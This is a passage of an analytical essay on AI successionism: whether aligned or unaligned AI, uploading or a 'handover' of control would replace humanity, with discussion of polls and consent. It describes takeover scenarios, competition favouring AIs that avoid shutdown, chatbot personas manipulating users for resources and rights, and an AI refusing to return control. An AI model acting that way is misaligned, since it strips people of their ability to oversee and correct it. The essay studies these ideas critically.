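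This does not justify letting just any AI take over, because an AI that did not value tolerance would not practise it. Soares also thinks the people who build a superintelligence should not impose their own opinions on the future. But a rule for leaving the future open also reflects somebody's values. A constitution that protects many ways of life is not neutral towards people who want to allow only one, though most people could live under it.

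### Another road to extinction

Torres accepts that an unaligned AI could be disastrous but objects to the future that safety advocates hope for instead. *AI Safety, Explained* traces the field to the choice Bill Joy posed in 2000, when he proposed giving up the most dangerous technologies. Bostrom and Yudkowsky did not want to give them up because they saw these technologies as the way to a posthuman civilisation. In Torres's account, Bostrom then defined existential risk so that failing to reach that civilisation would itself be a catastrophe, and alignment came to mean building a superintelligence that would bring that civilisation about. Torres concludes that the ultimate aims of AI safety, "as traditionally conceived", are broadly pro-extinctionist.

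There is good evidence for part of this history. Yudkowsky was a transhumanist before he worked on safety and remained one. Alexander clearly wants more from AI than safety. In an October 2026 letter that Torres quotes, he told the psychologist Steven Pinker that banning smarter-than-human AI for ever would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave".

But the history doesn't determine what alignment means. An AI that gives hospital patients the right dose is aligned with its makers' intentions, and they can build it without having a view about other galaxies. If people asked an aligned superintelligence to cure cancer and leave the species as it is, it would do that. Whether the outcome Torres fears happens depends on who gives the instructions and what they ask for.

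People might ask an aligned AI to upload their minds. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, whom Torres cites, thinks that anyone who pressed an upload button would be committing suicide by very sophisticated means. If he is right, an aligned AI that obeyed perfectly could help billions of people kill themselves by mistake. An AI that cared about them would at least tell them first whether it thought they would survive.

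Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism and six related movements, among them rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan grants that the label identifies assumptions people in Silicon Valley share without noticing, just as Republicans and Democrats share assumptions that a medieval peasant would notice. But Brennan objects that Torres assumes anyone who holds one of these beliefs holds them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman.

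Brennan also turns the charge back on Torres, who has called for slowing or halting technological innovation and ending economic growth, which might leave premature babies without incubators. For most of history only half of children reached 15, and now 96 per cent do. Brennan thinks the quarrel is entirely about what utopia should look like. The objection to lumping people together is fair and weakens any claim about what safety advocates in general want. However, someone can support incubators and growth and still think posthumans would push ordinary people out, a forecast Brennan's essay does not discuss.

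The protest movement shows how mixed the opposition to AI is. PauseAI wants a temporary pause in training the most powerful general systems. Commenting on Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, it quoted its own description of its members, which says that most consider themselves "techno-optimists" and that many had been excited about what AI could do for humanity. This is the group's own account, not a survey, and a techno-optimist need not want to be uploaded, but it makes PauseAI hard to see as a revolt against technology. Torres has been closer to Stop AI, whose founders wanted to break the law in ways that PauseAI would not allow. Transformer reports that Torres appeared on the first episode of Stop AI's podcast and that the group has criticised Yudkowsky, although he campaigns against the same companies.

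It is also hard to tell where the heads of those companies stand. Torres's case against Dario Amodei rests partly on his remark about what uploads might do for humanity. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei's sentence continues "but which also carry risks I find disquieting". It is in a list of things that could go wrong even if the world deals with the more obvious dangers. He also worries there that efforts to make people cleverer could make them unstable or hungry for power. Torres mentions that Amodei sees risks but adds that they are risks to overcome, because transcendence is the final goal. Amodei doesn't say this in the passage. He hopes that longer lives and changes to human biology will turn out well if people manage them responsibly, so he is open to enhancement, but his remark about uploads is closer to a warning than a plan.

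### Whether ordinary humans would last

Torres's forecast matters more than anyone's motives. If coexistence is bound to fail, people who sincerely want it will bring about replacement anyway. The argument in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* runs roughly as follows:

1. Posthumans or superintelligent AIs would surpass ordinary humans in technology, science, business and politics, so they would not need ordinary humans for anything.
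2. Ordinary humans would go on using land, energy and materials, which are limited.
3. The beings in charge could put these resources to uses they thought better.
4. Beings in charge do not for long keep others who are useless to them and get in the way.
5. So ordinary humans would soon die out.

Torres never states premise 4 outright, but asks why posthumans would keep us if we were "useless and in the way". People look after one another for many reasons besides usefulness. Families care for grandparents who can no longer work, and countries pay pensions to millions of people who will never have another job. Aligned AIs would by definition care about what humans want, and most humans want to go on living. Premise 4 is therefore weakest in the future that safety advocates are trying to reach.

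Torres replies that posthumans might have moral reasons to be rid of us. Yudkowsky once wondered whether we are "kind of too sad in some ways", and, according to Torres, he has compared keeping biological humans in a posthuman world to choosing to have a disabled child. That is an ugly comparison. A posthuman who thought this way might want no more biological humans to be born, without wanting to hurt anyone already alive.

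How much our use of resources would matter to a digital civilisation depends on its scale. The Earth catches only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that collected the rest could leave us the whole planet and give up almost nothing. Yudkowsky argued in a 2024 essay that the small size of this sacrifice doesn't mean a superintelligence would make it. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, was $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who wants it. Before anyone can collect sunlight in space, digital minds and farmers would also compete for the same fields and power stations.

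Christiano thinks even an unaligned AI might leave humans enough resources to survive. Humans care slightly about the wishes of creatures too weak to do anything for them, and he sees no reason to be sure that AIs would not. A trillionth of the universe's resources would be plenty for us. Still, he is not very reassured, and he put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent.

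Soares doubted that slight kindness in an AI would help. He said that if he had $5 to spend on fish, he might prefer to turn them into something that could learn the meaning of friendship, and the fish might think that no better than murder. Christiano answered that when normal people try to help someone and find that the person hates it, they try something else. He seems right about most people, but one powerful person convinced they know better could be enough to force such a change. Another participant worried that a mind with a trillionth part of human kindness might also have a trillionth part of human cruelty. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly* later described the dispute as unresolved.

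In a comment that bears directly on Torres's forecast, one participant in that exchange wrote that he loathed factory farming and would spend a large part of his own resources to end it, but would not mind a future with no chickens. Posthumans could feel the same way about us. Coexistence could then end without any crime or ill will, if they treated every living human kindly and offered uploading to anyone who wanted it, but did nothing to make sure that there was another generation.

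#### Law and property

Before posthumans existed, humans could protect themselves by writing laws that gave ordinary people rights and by keeping a share of the wealth. If world output grew a thousandfold and ordinary humans kept only 1 per cent of it, they would still be ten times as rich as now, assuming their population stayed the same. They could live on income from what they owned, as landlords do, without needing to do useful work.

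People ten times as rich as today could still go hungry if food prices rose faster than their incomes. This might happen if the owners of digital minds were willing to pay a hundred times today's rent to cover farmland with computers. A law that reserved land for farming would prevent this for as long as somebody enforced it. Posthumans would have some reason to enforce such laws, because they would own property too and would not want theft to become normal. But owners have often respected one another's property while taking that of outsiders. For example, colonial courts upheld contracts between settlers on land that the settlers had seized.

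Amodei argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the whole population. A government that ignores its workers faces strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who refuse to fire. If machines do the work and the fighting, people lose this leverage, and he fears that the unwritten bargain behind democracy may stop working. People would still have legal rights, but these would be much easier to repeal because people could no longer resist.

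#### Competition

Law, wealth and goodwill might protect humanity for a time and still give way to competition. Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution can happen without genes, as long as there is variation, some way of passing traits on, and a difference in how well the variants spread. AIs will differ, and developers will copy the designs that work, so the most successful designs will spread furthest. A company whose AI has to wait for a manager's approval will lose business to one whose AI does not. Hendrycks expects this competition to favour, over time, AIs that gather resources and avoid shutdown, even if no company set out to build one.

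A small example shows how this could undermine coexistence. Suppose that 99 per cent of resources belong to posthumans who leave room for ordinary people, and that their holdings grow by 10 per cent a year. The other 1 per cent belongs to posthumans who leave no room and so grow faster. With growth rates g for the considerate and h for the ruthless, the ruthless own half of everything after t years, where

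t = ln 99 / ln((1 + h) / (1 + g))

| Growth of the ruthless per year | Years until they own half |
|---|---|
| 11% | About 510 |
| 12% | About 255 |
| 15% | About 103 |
| 20% | About 53 |

Almost everyone in this example is well disposed to humans, but their goodwill does not protect us forever unless they are also willing to restrain the ruthless minority. The majority could easily do that at the start, by taxing the minority or refusing to trade with them, but not later. The example also assumes that sparing humans slows growth noticeably. If sparing us really means giving up only one part in two billion, the difference in growth would be tiny and the takeover would take an extremely long time.

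Jan Kulveit and five colleagues described a slower and less visible version in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they could not run without them. Firms needed workers and customers, states needed taxpayers and soldiers, and songs needed people to sing them. As AIs take over these roles, the institutions can keep running with less and less regard for people. Something similar can happen in countries with large oil revenues, where rulers who do not need to tax their people often listen to them less. Trouble in one system can also spread to the others, for example when companies that no longer need employees use their money to shape the laws.

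This account does not require an AI that wants power. Each AI could do exactly what its owner asked, such as cut costs or win an election, and the combined effect could still leave most people with no say and perhaps, in time, nothing to live on. Aligning each AI with its owner would not prevent that, because the harm comes from competition between owners. This makes it a better argument than Torres's for doubting coexistence. It replaces the questionable premise 4, about what beings in charge would want, with a claim about which of them would prosper.

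Still, this does not show that ordinary humans would "obviously" die out, to use Torres's word. Competition has limits wherever somebody can enforce them. Countries have kept some national parks for well over a century, even though the land would be worth more for building. A world with aligned superintelligence might be much better than ours at detecting and stopping people who broke an agreement. But an enforcer able to stop every ruthless competitor, everywhere and for ever, would be very powerful and would probably have to be an AI.

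### Handing over control

The safest protection against competition may therefore be the control succession that some opponents of replacement fear. This is roughly the appeal of what people in San Francisco call "handover", in which humanity survives and entrusts its direction to a benevolent AI. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo reports that after only three weeks of living in the city, she noticed how many people there saw handover as one of the better outcomes. Its supporters generally want to prevent extinction, and some have spent their careers trying to.

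Alexander describes several kinds of handover, and Teslo thinks he prefers the one titled "God". If people could satisfy themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would let it choose its own direction and humanity's, simply telling it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". A serious argument for this is that if the AI really is wiser than we are and cares about us as much as we care about ourselves, overruling it would usually make things worse for us.

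Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that an AI was benevolent enough. She also objects to the outcome itself, which looks to her more like a dystopia than the promised utopia. People would live in comfort but would no longer decide the direction of their civilisation, and she finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there. She has found no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another once machines had replaced them at work, and even relationships seem uncertain to her.

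Her worry about usefulness seems too strong. Grandparents and friends matter to each other without being the best in the world at anything, and Amodei thinks people could find purpose in projects and stories they love, once they stopped tying their worth to their economic value. Her worry about direction is harder to answer. Amodei himself imagines an AI that watches people at every moment and tells them exactly what to do and say, so that they lead a "good" life without freedom or pride in what they have achieved. Although these people would be alive, human and probably happier than most people today, Williams's slogan "Defend humanity" would still seem to apply to them.

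Whether aligned AI would replace humanity depends largely on what its builders mean by "aligned". An AI that is aligned because it does what people ask leaves the choice with them, which is why Christiano denies that relying on one means giving up control. An AI that is aligned because it has excellent values of its own would do what it thought best, whether or not people asked. The two would behave the same way until people wanted something the AI thought foolish. If, two hundred years after a handover, most people wanted to govern themselves again and accepted that they would do it worse, the first kind of AI would hand back control, while the second might refuse out of concern for them and be right about the consequences.

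A handover that people could reverse would be much less like replacement, but reversibility is hard to guarantee. Someone who has not made a decision for two hundred years may not know how to start, just as a pilot who always uses the autopilot loses the skill to land by hand. People might keep the skill by continuing to run some things themselves, such as schools and local courts, even where the AI would do better. Their worse decisions would do harm, perhaps even cause deaths. Alexander's argument implies that this harm would be needless. Someone who thinks that steering the future is part of what makes humanity matter would see it as necessary for us to still have a future of our own.

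## Who may decide, and what people say they want

An AI that refused to give back control would be overruling the people alive at the time. The engineers who built it would already have made a decision for billions of people who had never heard of their company. Someone who accepts everything Shiller says about happier machines can still object to that:

1. Replacing humanity, or handing over control for good, would change everyone's life profoundly, and nobody could undo it.
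2. People may impose so serious a change on others only if the others agree, or if everyone decides by a fair procedure that lets the losers try again later.
3. Nobody has everyone's agreement, and an irreversible change gives the losers no second chance.
4. So no company, government or generation may impose it, even if the successors would be better than us.

Similarly, a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however much the operation would help her. Replacement looks worse because someone else would benefit, as if the surgeon took her kidney to give to a stranger with more to live for.

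Premise 2 is the easiest to dispute. Governments tax people who would rather not pay, and they make some changes that no later vote can reverse, such as flooding a valley to build a reservoir. If every irreversible decision needed unanimity, one person could block them all. The premise is therefore plausible only when the stakes are very high. People who lose their valley can be compensated, can still vote and can live elsewhere, whereas if humanity were replaced, nobody would be left to compensate.

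### One upload, many uploads and a takeover

An adult who chooses to be uploaded passes this test if she understands the risk. She may be wrong to think she will survive, but people may also consent to operations that might kill them. Her family's grief does not entitle them to stop her, just as it would not entitle them to stop a daughter from entering a convent. But if Schneider is right that an upload is a duplicate, the woman has also arranged for a new person to be created with her memories, and that person did not consent. This need not be wrong, since no baby consents to being born either, but whoever makes the upload would owe it some of what parents owe a child.

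Widespread uploading is harder to judge, because everyone can agree to it even though almost nobody wants the result. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this pattern in 1978, using riots as his example. Suppose one person in a town of 100 will upload whatever the others do. Another will upload once one person has, because she would otherwise fall behind at work. The next will upload once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits until 99 have. All 100 upload, and each signs a consent form, yet 99 of them might have preferred that nobody start. If the second person had waited for two others instead of one, only the first person would have uploaded, though the town's wishes would have been almost the same.

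This kind of pressure is often called indirect coercion, though coercion usually involves a threat and the early uploaders threaten nobody. The first people to buy cars also made life harder for people who preferred to walk, and we don't say they violated anyone's rights. But a reluctant uploader gives up her body and, if the pessimists about survival are right, her life, while a reluctant driver only has to buy a car. Her consent to uploading means little if the alternative is ruin. Widespread uploading therefore passes the test only while people who refuse can still live decently, and competition might make that impossible.

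An AI takeover fails the test completely, but people might instead vote to give an AI permanent control. Even if 70 per cent voted for it, the result would be hard to defend. Losers usually accept an election partly because they may win the next one, and the losers of this vote would have no such chance. A twenty-year handover would be easier to defend, provided that people could really take control back.

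People might favour AI successors because an AI persuaded them to. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. He notes that some personas of ChatGPT 4o, an OpenAI model, had already persuaded people to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights. A far more capable system might win a vote on succession by a large margin without deserving to.

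### Replies to the argument from consent

A successionist can reply that future beings cannot consent either. Nobody asks children whether they want to exist, or whether they want to inherit a world that humans run. Defenders of the consent argument can accept this and say that consent protects people who exist, so unborn humans and unbuilt AIs have no veto.

Kulveit writes that people today have no moral right to make extinction-level decisions "for all future potential humans", or against what our ancestors would want. But anyone who counts potential humans has to explain why potential AIs do not count, and our ancestors would also have objected to many things we are glad of, such as religious freedom. The argument is easier to defend if it drops both appeals and relies only on the people alive when someone makes the decision.

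Another reply is that a ban on successors would also be a decision for everyone, including those who want successors and those whom a superintelligence might have cured. About 60 million people die every year, so some 600 million would die during a ten-year delay. That would be a serious loss, but it is a reason to want better medicine sooner rather than to replace humanity. Later generations could also lift a ban, unless its enforcers had become too powerful to remove or humanity had destroyed itself in some other way first.

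### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed using such a delay deliberately. In what they call the long reflection, humanity would first make itself reasonably safe from extinction, then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, working out what kind of future is worth having before doing anything irreversible. Kulveit makes a similar suggestion. He thinks that individuals and institutions could become much wiser than they are now, and that a handover a wiser humanity chose after reflection would be very different from one forced by competition.

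AI may not leave enough time for these decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last hundred years running ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led to a much riskier course. MacAskill and Moorhouse think some agreements, such as those on sharing power, will be possible only if people start work on them before the acceleration begins.

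A long reflection would require someone to slow AI down everywhere and keep it slow. The economist Robin Hanson has objected that only something like a world government could hold everyone back for so long. It is also unclear how people would know when to end the reflection, since philosophers have argued about ethics for some 2,500 years without agreeing. A more modest rule would forbid only the steps that nobody could reverse, and would expire every ten years unless people renewed it. This rule would not produce agreement either, but it would give each generation a say.

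### What the polls ask

Kulveit says that most humans want their children to inherit the future. This is probably true, but pollsters have mostly asked about other things. When they ask about AI replacing people, they usually mean workers. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), for example, asked whether AI would match or surpass human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, and whether participants would prefer it to a human. BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025) describes a Gallup survey in which 59 per cent of US adults expected AI to reduce the need for humans in important or creative tasks, though expecting this doesn't mean they want it.

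The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) came closer to the question of succession. It reports an online survey of 2,000 US adults in September and October 2025, which defined superhuman AI as systems that significantly exceed the best humans at almost every mental task. Thirty per cent of respondents thought that nobody should ever develop it. The total rises to 64 per cent when it includes those who would allow it only once developers had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Respondents preferred that scientific organisations and government regulators, rather than AI companies, determine whether and how to develop it.

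About two-thirds said the possible extinction of humanity was a good reason not to build such AI, and about as many said the same of AI replacing human decision-making. The 23 per cent who called extinction a bad reason may have thought it too unlikely to matter. Yet 58 per cent thought ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to build such AI, so many people seem to share transhumanist hopes without wanting to give up control. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, but its description mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks.

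Other polls show a more general unease. Quinnipiac University (2026) polled 1,397 American adults and found that 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 per cent a year earlier. Only 15 per cent were willing to work for an AI boss, according to TechSpot. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 US adults in August 2025, 47 per cent said that AI was bad for humanity and 31 per cent disagreed, according to Government Technology. Some of these people may just have been worried about their jobs. None of these questions was about whether people would accept successors that were conscious, happy and kind.

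### How people judge uploading

Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018), in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, used a story based on Moravec's operation. A scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one by one and copy them to a computer. His body falls limp, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal". In a pilot study of 268 Americans, religious people condemned him more and science-fiction fans condemned him less. Among 160 people tested at a public library in Finland, there was no clear difference between those who read that he had moved into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. In both samples, people who cared more about moral purity disapproved more.

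Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, gave a similar story to 1,007 people and measured approval on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.58 among people who did not believe in an afterlife, 4.21 among those who were unsure and 3.91 among believers, all close to neutral. But the scientist in the story acts alone and by choice, and participants are told that he wakes up, so they were judging uploading without any pressure on other people or any doubt about survival.

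Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, asked 128 people whether they would upload if their body were dying, and 38 per cent said yes. The participants had just spent about 70 minutes on a website that told the stories of two fictional uploads, and there was no control group, so the stories may have influenced their answers. Their greatest worry was that someone might torture or abuse an uploaded mind. Unequal access ranked around the middle of their worries, and the effect on humanity as a species near the bottom. People deciding about their own deaths may not think much about the species, so a whole town could upload without ever discussing it.

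### How people judge extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, found that 78 per cent of 183 Americans thought human extinction would be bad. They then gave larger samples, of 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, a comparison adapted from Derek Parfit. In one outcome there is no catastrophe, in another a catastrophe kills 80 per cent of people, and in the last it kills everyone. Parfit thought that the loss of the last survivors made the bigger difference, because it also meant the loss of all future generations. The table shows how many participants agreed with him, among those who had ranked the three outcomes in the expected order:

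| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile instead | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and any survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Most people apparently think of the victims first. The version about sterility comes closest to a peaceful replacement, because nobody dies. In Britain it doubled the share who thought the end of humanity made the bigger difference, but the increase in the United States could have been due to chance. No version mentioned successors. The utopian one said that if everyone died, "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever", which many successionists would deny.

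Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked two American samples, of 185 and 251 people, and 143 people in China whether extinction within 100 years would be good or bad. In each sample, 66 to 70 per cent said bad, 7 to 9 per cent said good, and the rest said neither. The loss of all human progress was among the reasons Americans endorsed most strongly for calling it bad. People with that reason in mind might have answered differently if they had imagined machines continuing our science. In one of the American surveys, the question specified that "no human being will ever live anymore", so someone who regards uploads as human could call that outcome bad and still welcome a world in which everyone had uploaded.

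### Why successionist ideas spread

In the Future of Life Institute survey, 52 per cent of respondents who worked on AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, the highest share of any group listed. People can support unrestricted development without wanting AI to replace us, but Kulveit also expects successionism to appeal most to those closely involved in developing AI.

His explanation starts with the conflicts in an AI developer's mind. She knows the argument that people would probably lose control of much more powerful minds, yet she is helping to build them. Like almost everyone, she wants to be the hero of her own story. She may grieve in advance over a world in which human achievements no longer count, dread a catastrophe, and fear ending up on the wrong side of history. She has also learned from the last few centuries that technology usually makes life better. These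 conflicts distress her, and successionism relieves the distress by letting her see herself as bringing a greater form of life into the world. He thinks milder justifications are more common, such as the idea that it is better if the good guys build it first.

According to Kulveit, successionists can build their case largely from ideas that are already popular. Contempt for humans as violent apes, or guilt about what we have done to nature and animals, makes our disappearance seem less sad. Campaigns against racism and cruelty to animals taught people to widen their moral concern, and successionists can present AI as the next step. Moravec's description of machines as our children makes it seem natural for them to inherit the world. Other writers present the outcome as inevitable, or celebrate power and conquest. Kulveit's example of the second is the investor Marc Andreessen, whose "Techno-Optimist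 Manifesto" borrows from Filippo Marinetti, a co-author of the Fascist Manifesto. Chatbots that claim to be conscious may also help successionism spread, because they can persuade users to protect them, though AI companies often train their chatbots to deny being conscious.

Kulveit offers no experiment or survey to support this, and a simpler explanation for AI workers' enthusiasm is that people who like AI choose to work on it. His account also doesn't explain why Moravec became a successionist in the 1980s, when few people thought AI research was dangerous. But Kulveit is mainly trying to explain why the idea spreads, not who thought of it first.

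Even if he is right about the causes, successionism could still be true. Suppose a woman wants to get home, and so persuades herself that the old bridge she must cross is safe. The bridge may be sound, and the way to find out is to inspect it. But if she would have believed the same of a rotten bridge, her confidence is not evidence that this one is safe. Similarly, if distress would lead developers to successionism whether it was true or false, the number of developers who believe it does not count in its favour.

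Laakasuo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, found that people who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others, approved more of uploading. This is not an objection to uploading either, because an unflattering fact about the people who hold a view does not show that the view is wrong.

Kulveit says he thinks successionism is "both false and dangerous", but he argues against it only briefly, in an appendix. A commenter complained that it was bad form to analyse opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and said that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had similar worries about belief in AI doom and had made notes on it.

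Opposition to successionism can also be explained by psychological motives. A campaigner who expects AI to kill everyone can see herself as a hero, one of the few who know a terrible secret, and she need not blame herself much if she fails, because she never expected to succeed. Evolution would probably have made us want humanity to continue whether or not it was worth preserving. If a belief's causes could discredit it, the belief that humans ought to remain would therefore be as doubtful as successionism. The argument from consent is less vulnerable to this objection because it depends on what people want, not on why they want it. A patient's refusal of an operation still counts as a refusal, even if it comes from an inherited fear of knives.
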